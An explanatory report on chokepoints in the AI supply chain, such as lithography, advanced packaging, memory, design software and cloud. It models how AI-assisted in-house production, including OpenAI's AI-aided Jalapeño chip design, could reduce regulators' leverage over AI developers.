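# How AI-enabled self-sufficiency could erode the chokepoints that AI governance relies on

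## What are the chokepoints in AI development, and how do they give regulators leverage?

AI governance is the laws, standards and institutions through which governments and outside organisations try to influence how companies build and use AI. Much of it covers the finished product, including what a company may sell and who pays when the product does harm, but some of it covers the inputs. A company training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of AI capability) needs specialised chips, electricity, data and software, and it buys or rents most of these from other firms. A government with authority over one of those firms can forbid the sale or attach conditions to it, even if it has no authority over the developer.

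An input to AI development is a chokepoint if developers need it, few suppliers provide it, and a government can reach those suppliers. Office laptops are not a chokepoint, because many firms sell them. Chinese refineries produce almost all of the world's gallium, a metal, so Beijing can use it as a chokepoint but Washington cannot.

A regulator's leverage is the burden it can attach to an input before the buyer finds another way to get it or does without. That depends on the buyer's alternatives as much as on the regulator's powers. The buyer may start producing the input itself (self-sufficiency), obtain it in breach of the control (evasion), or find a way to get the same result with less of it. It also matters whether a firm or a whole country becomes self-sufficient. All three responses can look like a failure of the control, but a smuggler still depends on the original manufacturer,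 unlike a country with its own factories. AI is relevant to self-sufficiency because engineers now use it to help design chips, and developers use it to write software and generate training data that they might once have bought.

### From minerals to models

The AI supply chain starts with minerals. Smelters make silicon, the base material of most chips, from quartz. Refineries recover gallium as a by-product of processing bauxite into alumina. Some chips need gallium, but so little that it barely affects their cost. AI development also needs electricity, which is limited mainly by the grid. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the typical wait for a new American power plant to connect at about five years. Power is a bottleneck for developers, but no single seller controls that queue, and the authorities that grant permits and connections hold most of the leverage.

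Engineers design a chip with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which they use to lay out and check circuits. At tape-out, they send the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It prints the finest patterns using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Those machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

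An AI chip's processor has to draw data from memory very quickly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of the world's HBM. Joining the memory and processor dies is a separate and difficult step called advanced packaging, which TSMC also dominates. Nvidia designs most of the finished AI chips.

Thousands of these chips go into a data centre. Developers may own their data centres, but many rent computing power, or "compute", from a cloud provider, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Some rules apply only to models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, is above a certain amount.

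The remaining inputs are data, software and existing models, none of which are physical. Developers gather training data from the internet, license it from publishers and platforms, or buy it from companies such as Scale AI and Mercor, which supply and label it. Much of the software is free. Nearly every AI system, including commercial frontier models, depends on open-source packages that outsiders wrote, according to *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026). Anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and a developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice known as distillation.

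Evaluation comes last, and it means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. A third-party audit is an assessment of a developer's models or practices by a body the developer does not control.

### Denying access and gathering information

The standard account of what a government can do with control over a central supplier comes from two political scientists who were writing about banks and the internet. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, start from the observation that global networks tend to grow a few hubs through which most of the traffic passes. Firms build the hubs because centralisation is efficient. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can then deny others access to it, or gather information from what passes through. Farrell and Newman name these the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect, the latter after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building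 in which a central observer could watch everyone else. (In writing about AI, "chokepoint" usually means the input itself, whichever use a government makes of it.)

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels whose messaging system by 2016 served some 11,000 financial institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could force SWIFT to hand over information and to cut a country off. On the internet, the United States could gather information because enough traffic ran through American companies and cables, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

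A central supplier gives a state leverage only if the state has jurisdiction over it and the laws and agencies to give it orders. Where the central suppliers are in several countries, those countries have to act together. In AI, the lithography machines come from the Netherlands, the most advanced chips from Taiwan, and most of the memory from South Korea, so Washington cannot cut off the whole supply chain by itself. It may rarely need to cut off supply, because a credible threat of refusal can be enough to make a buyer accept conditions. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that a position in the network brings.

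The main instruments of AI governance fit fairly well into these two uses, denying access and gathering information. Supplier controls, such as a licence requirement for exporting chips or lithography machines, deny access. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for the cloud gather information by requiring providers to identify their customers and report certain uses. Satellite pictures and company filings can reveal who owns a large data centre, but as Sastry and colleagues note, the owner mostly rents it out, and only the provider can tell a regulator to whom. The provider can also cut off a customer's access, so KYC rules can lead to denial too. Third-party audits also gather information, but they otherwise fit the scheme badly because an auditor receives only what the developer chooses to provide.

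Farrell and Newman argue that hubs are self-reinforcing in the short to medium term. Every bank that joins SWIFT makes it more useful to the others, and a challenger would have to persuade many banks to switch at once. They disagree with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected asymmetries in a network to shrink as its gaps fill in.

The inputs to AI are an awkward case for this dispute. ASML is protected mainly by how extraordinarily hard its machines are to build, and less by the benefit a foundry gets from using the same machines as its rivals. A barrier of this kind may be very high, but one capable newcomer could overcome it without anyone else having to switch suppliers. Farrell and Newman's own article includes a historical parallel, in which Germany responded to Britain's near monopoly over the world's submarine telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless.

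### Why compute is easier to govern than data or ideas

If a regulator could pick any input to work through, Sastry and colleagues would advise compute. Their case rests on four properties.

- **It is detectable.** A large AI data centre holds tens of thousands of chips. They calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, large when they wrote, would draw over 25 megawatts before anyone counted the cooling.
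- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and while one customer is running a computation on it another cannot. A published dataset or algorithm has no such limit, since anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
- **It is quantifiable.** Officials can count chips, and they can measure each chip's speed, memory and connections to other chips.
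- **It comes from a concentrated supply chain.** A handful of companies dominate design, lithography and fabrication.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate data low for detectability and concentration of supply, algorithms low for detectability, and human talent low for quantifiability. They rate trained models as highly concentrated but hard to detect and quantify. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, though it is hard to think of a serious case for reversing any of them.

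The properties correspond to the two uses of a central position. A regulator can gather information about compute because it is visible and countable, and can deny access to it because it is excludable. Concentration makes both easier, because officials need to deal with only a few firms. But concentration depends on the state of the industry in a way the other properties do not. Chips will draw power and take up space whoever makes them, while the small number of makers could change, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. The limits they list for their approach include progress in algorithms and hardware, and the incentive that controls create for evasion and for separate supply chains.

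Detecting a data centre does not reveal what is running inside it. The whole approach also suits training better than use, because a copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, and once its weights are public, individuals can run it where regulators aren't monitoring.

### How concentrated each input is

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to measure how concentrated a market is among a few suppliers. The index is the sum of the squares of every supplier's percentage market share. Four firms with a quarter of the market each score 25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

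Akimitsu applies this index to the whole AI supply chain, using figures as of July 2026. TSMC has about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging market, which gives an index of 90², or 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out the other 10 per cent, as if it were split among many tiny firms. If a single rival held all of it, the index would be 8,200, so the omission makes little difference.

| Input | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
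|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model usage | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software (EDA) | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China, counted as one supplier) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
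| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Concentration rises steeply towards the physical inputs. The figures at the top of the table are the least reliable. The model usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a single platform that routes requests to many models, so it excludes people who use a chatbot directly. The cloud figure uses share of revenue as a proxy for installed computing capacity, and it covers cloud infrastructure in general, not specifically the clusters that can train a frontier model. The packaging and memory figures are also industry estimates, but they could be quite wrong without changing the overall pattern. If TSMC's share of packaging were 75 per cent, for example, the index would still exceed 5,600.

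The cloud figure may also understate regulators' leverage, because a government's control over suppliers depends on their country, and the three largest cloud providers are all American. Their combined 63 per cent share puts the index at at least 3,969 when measured by country instead of by firm. Akimitsu finds the same gap among model developers, where the index is around 490 by firm and, on provisional figures for 2026, about 5,539 by country. A market can look open to an economist and still offer one government a good deal of control. The reverse also happens, as with gallium.

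Akimitsu also argues that when an essential input makes up a tiny share of a product's cost, the threat comes much more from losing the supply than from paying more for it. A small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. A 10 per cent rise in its price would then add a hundredth of one per cent to the cost of the chip, which nobody would notice. If the gallium stopped arriving, however, the chip could not be made at any price. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

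This seems right for minerals, Akimitsu's main subject, but it applies less well to chips. Hardware accounts for most of the cost of owning an AI data centre, so a regulator can have some effect by raising chip prices without cutting off supply. Even a complete cutoff can take a while to affect a buyer with a stockpile. Still, the argument explains why governments use licences more than taxes to exploit a chokepoint. It also implies that a buyer might pay far more than the price of an input to escape a chokepoint, because everything the buyer makes with that input is at stake.

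### Mapping who depends on whom

Market shares describe one input at a time, whereas *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to map the connections between firms. The researchers started with 36 model developers and ran Google searches on each for every month since November 2022, looking for partnerships, deals, investments and similar ties. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded, owned or regulated whom from the results, which came to over 13,000 documents. After cleaning, the map has 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links. The researchers checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. Of the other five, four had sources they could not check and one had the wrong status.

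To find chokepoints, the researchers sorted the organisations into clusters that deal mostly with one another, then counted each organisation's links to members of other clusters. Google has the most, with 574, followed by OpenAI (496), Microsoft (459) and Nvidia (443). Among links involving computing hardware, Nvidia leads with 165, more than three times as many as second-place AMD. TSMC has 27, and ASML is not in the top ten.

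That last result seems to conflict with Akimitsu's measure, by which ASML is the tightest point in the entire chain. The results differ because Cen and colleagues measure how many separate parts of the industry an organisation connects. A firm that sells an irreplaceable machine to a few customers has few links, even though each one matters enormously. Their concentration index for computing hardware, equivalent to about 540 on the 10,000-point scale, also counts documented relationships rather than sales, and they say that weighting by revenue would probably raise it. When they rank suppliers by how far upstream they sit, TSMC does come first.

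Public documents also omit undisclosed deals, and press releases can overstate the deals they announce. The searches were in English and started from model developers, so coverage is thinner for the mines and machine-makers, where Akimitsu finds the most concentration. About 80 per cent of the relationships in a given month rest on a single document. The map is probably most useful to a regulator for gathering information, since it shows which few companies deal with nearly everyone, but it is a poor guide to which companies could stop production by refusing to deal.

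### Audits are a different kind of input

Auditing meets almost none of the conditions for a chokepoint. A developer can train and release a model without an outside audit unless a law or contract requires one. Good evaluators may be scarce, but no single firm dominates auditing as ASML dominates lithography, and a new firm can open without spending decades developing a machine. An auditor also depends on its customer, the reverse of the chip trade, because only the developer can give it access to the model, the training records and the people who built the model.

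The leverage that audits give over developers must therefore come from something other than scarcity. So far, much of it has come from voluntary commitments, which companies can withdraw. Brackett traces the pre-release evaluations of new models by governments and nonprofits to such commitments by the AI companies. A legislature could make an audit a condition of selling a model, and large customers or insurers could insist on one before they sign a contract. This leverage would depend on the developer wanting to reach a market, and would last as long as someone with power over that market refused to accept the developer's own word.

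## When does AI make it cheaper to build an input than to buy it?

A developer will accept the conditions attached to an input only while every way of avoiding them costs more. One way to avoid them is to make the input in-house. Economists have studied this choice, called the make-or-buy decision, since the 1930s.

### Why firms make some things and buy others

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist because coordinating production through market prices is costly. A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each deal. A long-term contract must leave details open because the buyer can't foresee exactly what it will want years later. Inside a firm, a manager's instructions replace most of these deals. But managers make more mistakes as they organise more transactions, so a firm tends to grow until organising one more internally would cost as much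 as making it on the market.

Coase also noticed that a sales tax applies to what firms buy from one another but not to what they make for themselves. Quotas and price controls can work the same way, and all of these measures encourage firms to produce in-house, though Coase doubted that they explained why firms exist. Export licences and customer checks similarly burden firms that buy an input but not firms that make their own, unless a separate rule covers in-house production.

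Coase said little about which inputs a firm would make. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, looks at whether a buyer and supplier have to invest in assets that would be worth little outside their relationship. If the assets are generic, either side can walk away, and a simple contract usually works. Specific assets make the two sides dependent on each other, which makes it more attractive for one firm to own both stages of production. A developer that has spent years writing software for one company's chips is in this position, because it would have to rewrite the software to use another company's. The danger, which economists call hold-up, is that once one side has made its investment, the other can demand better terms.

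The best-known evidence comes from Paul Joskow's studies of coal mines and power stations. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Economic Governance* (2009), the scientific background to Williamson's prize, describes them. Coal is expensive to move, so a power station near a single isolated mine depends heavily on it. Joskow found short and fairly basic contracts where there were alternatives nearby, but the most isolated pairs of mines and power stations had contracts of up to fifty years or a common owner.

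AI developers also worry that a government could order a supplier to stop selling to them. A supplier that exploits its position normally wants to keep selling, only on better terms, but a government may not care about the lost sale, and a fifty-year contract is little protection against its order. Developers may therefore want to make an input themselves even when the supplier is cheap and has always been reliable.

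### A simple model

Suppose a developer needs a quantity Q of some input over a planning period of, say, ten years. It builds the input itself when

F + cQ < (p + g)Q

Here F is the fixed cost of learning to make the input and setting up production, c is the cost of making each unit after that, p is the supplier's price per unit, and g is the burden that regulation adds to each unit bought. That burden includes fees, paperwork, delays, and any restriction the developer would pay to avoid.

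The regulator's total leverage is the largest burden, gQ, that the developer will bear before it builds:

leverage = F + cQ − pQ

If the result is negative, the developer would build even without regulation.

AI can reduce F, but only the part that consists of work AI can do. Call the cost of that work W, and let a be the factor by which AI raises its productivity. Call the rest K. It covers buildings, machines, materials and the cost of waiting for things that take a fixed time. Then

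F = W/a + K

The figures below are hypothetical. Both cases assume that AI makes the work ten times as productive (a = 10).

| | Software tool | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Work AI can do (W) | $95m | $3bn |
| Physical and waiting costs (K) | $5m | $17bn |
| Cost of buying (pQ) | $10m | $5bn |
| Running cost of own production (cQ) | $2m | $2bn |
| Fixed cost (F), before and after AI | $100m → $14.5m | $20bn → $17.3bn |
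| Leverage, before and after AI | $92m → $6.5m | $17bn → $14.3bn |

For the software tool, F falls to 95/10 + 5 = $14.5m, and leverage to 14.5 + 2 − 10 = $6.5m. The largest burden a regulator can impose before the developer writes its own tool drops from about nine times the tool's price to about two-thirds of it. The factory's leverage falls by only 16 per cent, and the regulator can still impose a burden almost three times what the developer spends on the input.

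More capable AI would widen the gap. Once a passes about 32, the software developer would write its own tool with no regulation to escape. For the factory, even free and instant labour would leave leverage at 17 + 2 − 5 = $14bn. What matters most for a chokepoint is therefore the size of K, and improvements in AI make little difference where K is most of the cost. (Robots or better factory designs might reduce K itself, which the model ignores.)

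### What makes building harder than the model implies

The software figures are probably too favourable to building, because they are based on the home-made tool being as good as the bought one, whose faults the supplier may have spent decades correcting. If the home-made tool's faults cost the developer $20m in lost work over the period, that loss counts as a cost of building, and leverage goes back up from $6.5m to $26.5m. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) also distinguishes between getting work done and having someone who can defend it and stand behind it. A supplier with a long record offers some of that assurance, which a tool that AI wrote last month can't.

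Testing can also undo much of the saving. An engineer with AI may write code ten times as fast, but AI doesn't shorten a three-month trial. Suppose $15m of the $95m pays for this kind of testing. That $15m then belongs in K, so F falls only to 80/10 + 20 = $28m, and leverage is $20m, about three times the original estimate. Misclassifying even a small share of the cost makes a large difference because AI makes the rest of the work so much cheaper.

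Tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled people have never written down, has a similar effect. AI can't learn it from documents, so the productivity factor will be lower for work that relies on it. If AI made half of the $95m of work ten times as productive and the other half only twice as productive, the work would cost $28.5m and leverage would be $25.5m. This obstacle may not last, since a company can record more of what its experts do and train models on the records, but a newcomer has no experts to record.

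Scale matters more than any of these. F is roughly the same however much a developer uses a tool, so a large buyer spreads it over more use. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) applies the same model, without the regulatory burden, to companies deciding whether to do legal work in-house. In that version, a company builds once the quantity it needs reaches F/(p − c). The software developer in the example would have needed 12.5 times its actual volume to justify building before AI, and needs about 1.8 times as much afterwards. A developer ten times its size would save $80m in running costs by making the tool, which would justify spending $14.5m to build it but not the $100m needed before AI. The largest developers, with which AI governance is mostly concerned, are therefore the first that can stop buying.

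A country can build inputs that none of its firms could justify building alone. Its government can combine the needs of every domestic developer, which makes Q larger, and can pay F from public funds even if the project would lose money. Combining demand may save less on the factories themselves, because serving ten times as many customers takes more factories, but the country has to learn how to run one only once.

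### How the fear of a cut-off uses up leverage

For a developer that fears losing its supply, that risk adds to the cost of buying. Suppose the software developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a government will stop the sale, and that this would cost it $200m, giving an expected loss of $10m. Before AI, it would have accepted that risk because the expected loss was far smaller than the regulator's $92m of leverage. Now that the leverage is only $6.5m, the expected loss is enough to make the developer build, even before the regulator imposes any requirement.

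Threats to cut off supply and conditions on supply both give buyers a reason to build the input themselves. A government that often makes such threats therefore can't ask as much of buyers in return for continued supply.

However, if AI can write a replacement in a few weeks, a cut-off would do much less than $200m of damage, and the developer could keep buying until it happened. It might keep a half-finished replacement as insurance. A factory takes years to build, so starting after the cut-off would be too late. Fear of being cut off may therefore cause the most advance building for physical inputs, even though they are the hardest to build, and governments rather than firms are likely to pay for it.

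### Four ways to stop buying

A developer has four lawful ways to escape a burden on an input: build the input, adopt an open-source substitute, find another supplier, or reduce its need for the input. A sensible developer takes the cheapest option, so the leverage formula should use the cost of that option, which may not be F + cQ, the cost of building.

In the software example, if the developer could have adapted and run a free open-source program for $12m, the regulator had only $2m of leverage to begin with, not $92m, and cheaper building would not reduce that $2m. Claims that AI has destroyed a chokepoint therefore need checking against what the other ways around it already cost.

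A regulator's options also depend on which exit the developer takes. If a developer makes its own input, officials have no outside supplier to regulate, but they can still regulate the developer if it is in their jurisdiction. With open-source software, there may be no sale to license, and copies remain available after the original author withdraws. Switching to another supplier helps the developer only if the rule does not cover the new supplier or the new supplier absorbs some of the burden.

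A developer that halves its use of an input also halves any burden that regulators impose per unit, and may fall below a threshold at which a rule applies. But it still depends on the supplier for the other half, and building the input itself becomes less attractive because it has fewer units over which to spread the fixed cost F.

AI can reduce the cost of all four by adapting open-source code, looking for efficiencies, and connecting products from different sellers. *Going Headless?* (2026) concerns the last of these in the market for specialised AI products. Customers could always build a product, buy a complete one, or assemble one from several providers' parts, but making the parts work together usually cost more than the premium for a complete product. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) lower that cost. A regulator that dealt with one seller of a complete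 product might then have to deal with five sellers of parts, some of them abroad.

### AI also makes buying cheaper

Suppliers can use AI too, so their prices may also fall, whereas the model so far has held them fixed while AI cut the cost of building. Coase observed in a footnote about the telephone that most inventions reduce both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of using the market, so whether firms grow or shrink depends on which falls further. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that AI's net effect on what companies do in-house is ambiguous.

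A supplier's price cut can raise leverage by no more than the buyer currently pays. In the software example, the developer was paying $10m, so even if the supplier gave the tool away, leverage would rise only from $6.5m to $16.5m, far short of the original $92m. In the factory example, cutting the price from $5bn to $2.3bn would return leverage to its original $17bn. Price cuts can therefore fully offset AI's effect on leverage where that effect is small, but only a small part of it where it is large.

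A supplier without competitors may not cut its price at all. If the software supplier had charged $100m instead of $10m, the regulator's leverage before AI would have been only $2m, because the supplier would already have been charging almost as much as the buyer would pay to avoid building. The more a monopolist charges, the less room is left for regulation to add to the buyer's costs before the buyer chooses to build. When AI makes building a credible threat, the supplier has a reason to lower its price. Its profits may then absorb some of the burden of regulation that would otherwise drive the customer away.

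AI may also make contracting cheaper. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could find prices, negotiate, draft contracts and check compliance at very low cost. If so, firms would have less reason to bring work in-house. *The Headless Firm* (2026) also predicts that many firms will shrink, but makes an exception for systems that would be costly to move, where Williamson's reasons for integration still hold.

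Easier contracting helps regulators by keeping developers in the market, where there are suppliers to regulate. It may also make a given rule less burdensome if AI can handle the paperwork. But it makes changing suppliers easier too. This doesn't help a foundry that wants to replace ASML's lithography machines, because there is no alternative. It could help a developer much more in cloud computing or data, where there are many sellers.

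It is also uncertain whether AI will push firms toward building or buying. Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?* points out that the internet cut the cost of dealing with outside contractors. Bergeaud and colleagues found that French firms spent more on outsourcing after they got broadband. AI could have the same effect, but people can also use it to fake a convincing supplier, with a website and satisfied customers, and an AI agent that was reliable last month may behave differently this month. If checking outsiders becomes expensive enough, firms will prefer to do the work themselves. This problem seems much more serious for anonymous contractors than for the few well-known companies that sell AI chips.

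### Evidence from legal work and freelancing

There is little direct evidence on whether AI developers now build more of their own inputs, but economists have begun to study other industries. Zhang and colleagues looked at American legal services, where companies can hire their own lawyers or use outside firms. Among lawyers who were private-sector employees, the share working outside law firms rose from 22.8 per cent in 2010 to 28.7 per cent in 2019 and was 29.0 per cent in 2024. Most of the move in-house happened before generative AI, and industries that adopted AI faster did not see a larger increase in in-house lawyers.

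That is only limited evidence against a rush to build. Headcount is a poor measure of how much work a legal department does, because lawyers with AI can take on more work without new hires. The employment figures also stop in 2024, and the tools have changed since. On a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, the share of tasks that the best system completed in full rose from about 7 per cent in May 2026 to 25 per cent in October. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, suggest that this limited reliability may explain why companies have not brought more work in-house. If they are right, better tools could remove that obstacle fairly soon.

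Individuals, by contrast, went to court without a lawyer more often. In federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share with a party who had no lawyer stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent for nearly two decades, then rose from 11.6 per cent in the 2022 fiscal year to 16.8 per cent in 2025. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the share rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in the same districts, or by 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The rise was concentrated in suits that require a lot of drafting, such as civil rights cases. The researchers found no rise in small-claims filings in California, where the form is one page long.

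This fits the model, since AI cut the cost of the writing. But household spending on lawyers did not fall. Some people who represented themselves would probably never have hired a lawyer, so when more people build an input themselves, suppliers don't necessarily lose an equal number of customers.

Companies may also have moved work to other suppliers. Revenue at the largest American law firms grew by 13 per cent in 2025 while their billable hours barely rose, and demand grew faster at cheaper firms. Clients were already moving work to cheaper firms before generative AI, so AI's contribution is unclear.

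Freelance work is a clearer case of replacement. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works, to follow firms that had bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork before ChatGPT appeared. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

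Stevens compares firms that had relied on freelancers to different degrees, and estimates that they spent an extra 3 to 30 cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. The lower figure comes from the firms that had relied on freelancers most. Their freelance spending was already unusually high in late 2021, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal. The estimate also leaves out the cost of any extra engineers the firms hired to run the AI. Spending on AI rose by more than five times as much as spending on freelancers fell, so most of the increase must have paid for something other than replacing freelancers.

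Freelance tasks, like the software tool in the example, are mostly labour, and a customer can usually check the result without a factory or a laboratory. They are therefore weak evidence about inputs with a large K. The firms in Stevens's data also did not become strictly self-sufficient, because they replaced many freelancers with two AI companies. A developer that writes its own tools with a rented model has likewise exchanged one supplier for another.

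Young companies are just as hard to classify. *AI-Native Firms* compares American start-ups built around AI with others from the same industry and period, and finds that they have 25 per cent fewer staff at similar valuations. The lower headcount could mean that AI lets each employee do more in-house, or that these firms buy more from outside. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that some datasets on AI measure the capabilities firms build and others measure what they outsource, so studies can reach different conclusions about the same economy. A start-up that writes its own accounting software with a rented model could count as a builder in one dataset and a buyer in another.

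## Can AI developers now design their own chips?

In the make-or-buy model above, chip design is closer to the software tool than to the factory, because it takes engineers, software and computing time but almost nothing physical until the finished design goes to a foundry. It is still expensive. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a leading-edge chip at well over $400 million, and the time at 18 to 36 months for a team of hundreds. AI now does part of that work. In 2026 OpenAI used AI to help design a chip that competes with Nvidia's at running models. A rich developer can therefore design its own chips, although OpenAI needed partners and still buys Nvidia's chips to train its models.

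The two chokepoints in AI chip design are Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and the three companies that make most electronic design automation (EDA) software. A developer that designs its own chips can stop relying on Nvidia, but it remains just as dependent on the EDA companies because designing chips requires EDA software.

### From specification to tape-out

A chip starts as a specification of what it should do and how fast. Architects divide the work among processing units, memories and the connections between them. Engineers then write the design in a language such as Verilog, describing how data moves through the chip on each tick of its clock. The result, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, looks like software but describes circuits that all operate at once. Synthesis software converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections.

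Physical design turns the netlist into a layout that a foundry can manufacture. Engineers arrange the large blocks, plan the power supply, place the individual cells, distribute the clock signal and route the wires (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *PDAGENT-BENCH*). Placing a block badly early on can make the wiring impossible much later, so engineers go back and repeat steps many times. They can tape out once every signal arrives within its clock cycle and the layout follows all the foundry's rules.

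Throughout this process, engineers verify that the design does what the specification requires. Krishna and colleagues report that verification often takes more than half of the total budget. A single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and a company can't fix a faulty circuit with a software update.

AI helps with each of these steps, but with some more than others. The most impressive result in architecture is in *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera et al., 2026), in which a Berkeley team used AI agents to improve BOOM, an open-source processor core that researchers had worked on for more than a decade. The agents proposed changes, wrote the RTL and ran standard test programs, while a separate system that they could not alter scored the results. In less than a month, without an engineer intervening, they raised the work done per clock tick by 85 per cent and the clock speed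 by 27 per cent. Together these gains made the core about 2.3 times as fast (1.85 × 1.27), though it also took up a third more area. However, the team had first spent many months designing the procedure, and BOOM had a lot of room for improvement because it was far behind the best commercial processors.

When agents write RTL, they sometimes treat it as ordinary software. Krishna and colleagues describe an agent that tried to speed up a circuit by reducing the number of dependent lines of code, which does not make a circuit faster. The agent eventually corrected the mistake using timing reports from the design tools. In physical design, the main difficulty is operating the tools, which engineers control with scripts. Li and colleagues tested eleven models on writing these scripts. The best, GPT-5.5, scored about 80 per cent on textbook questions but wrote correct scripts for two leading layout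 programs on the first attempt only 42 to 46 per cent of the time. In about 92 per cent of failed scripts, the model had chosen the right command but got its details wrong. That is probably one of the easier weaknesses to fix, since the details are in the manuals.

Chips also need analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages, for jobs such as regulating power. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 passed five of six analogue tasks in tests on a university's own servers. It failed the one that required diagnosing a fault from its symptoms.

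### OpenAI's nine months

In June, OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The company said the project had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was a record for an advanced chip of this kind.

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. This is compatible with the nine-month figure, which covers only the time from the first RTL to tape-out, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The nine months therefore leave out recruiting the team and at least some of the architecture work, since the timeline OpenAI showed at the Hot Chips conference in August includes an architectural concept in late 2024.

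After tape-out, the chip still has to be produced in volume. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of the year's output near its end. Volume production would then come about three and a half years after the first hires, and the nine months are roughly a fifth of that time. A government that cut off a developer's chip supply would therefore have much longer than nine months before the developer's own chips arrived in quantity.

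It is hard to establish how much of the speed came from AI. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI explored different implementations and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying. The company told SemiAnalysis that AI had cut the area of the matrix engines, which do most of a language model's arithmetic, by 10 per cent, and the area of another set of arithmetic units by 8 per cent. It did not give the exact operating conditions behind those figures. The percentage saving for the whole chip must be smaller. For example, if the matrix engines filled 40 per cent of the chip, shrinking them by 10 per cent would free 4 per cent of its area.

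*Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) relays an interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that engineers gave the AI components they had already optimised, and that it then searched for better versions and saved weeks. That saving can explain only a little of the gap between OpenAI's schedule and the usual one. OpenAI also credits the chip company Broadcom, its partner on Jalapeño, and close cooperation between its own hardware and software teams. Shan and colleagues are convinced that AI sped up the design, but they also mention money, pragmatic choices and an exceptionally good team.

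AI may have helped more by making late changes easier. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. Design teams normally dread late changes because they have to redo finished work and may introduce new bugs. If AI can redo the work quickly, a team can start designing before it settles the specification, which saves time that area figures don't measure.

### How good the chip is

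OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs, using three models with public weights. It compared the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 systems. The benchmark measures work in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's peak work per watt, relative to Nvidia | Peak work per chip, relative to Nvidia | Shortest time per request, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
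|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.1 times | 1.03 s and 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 0.8 times | 1.65 s and 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 0.8 times | 1.56 s and 5.31 s |

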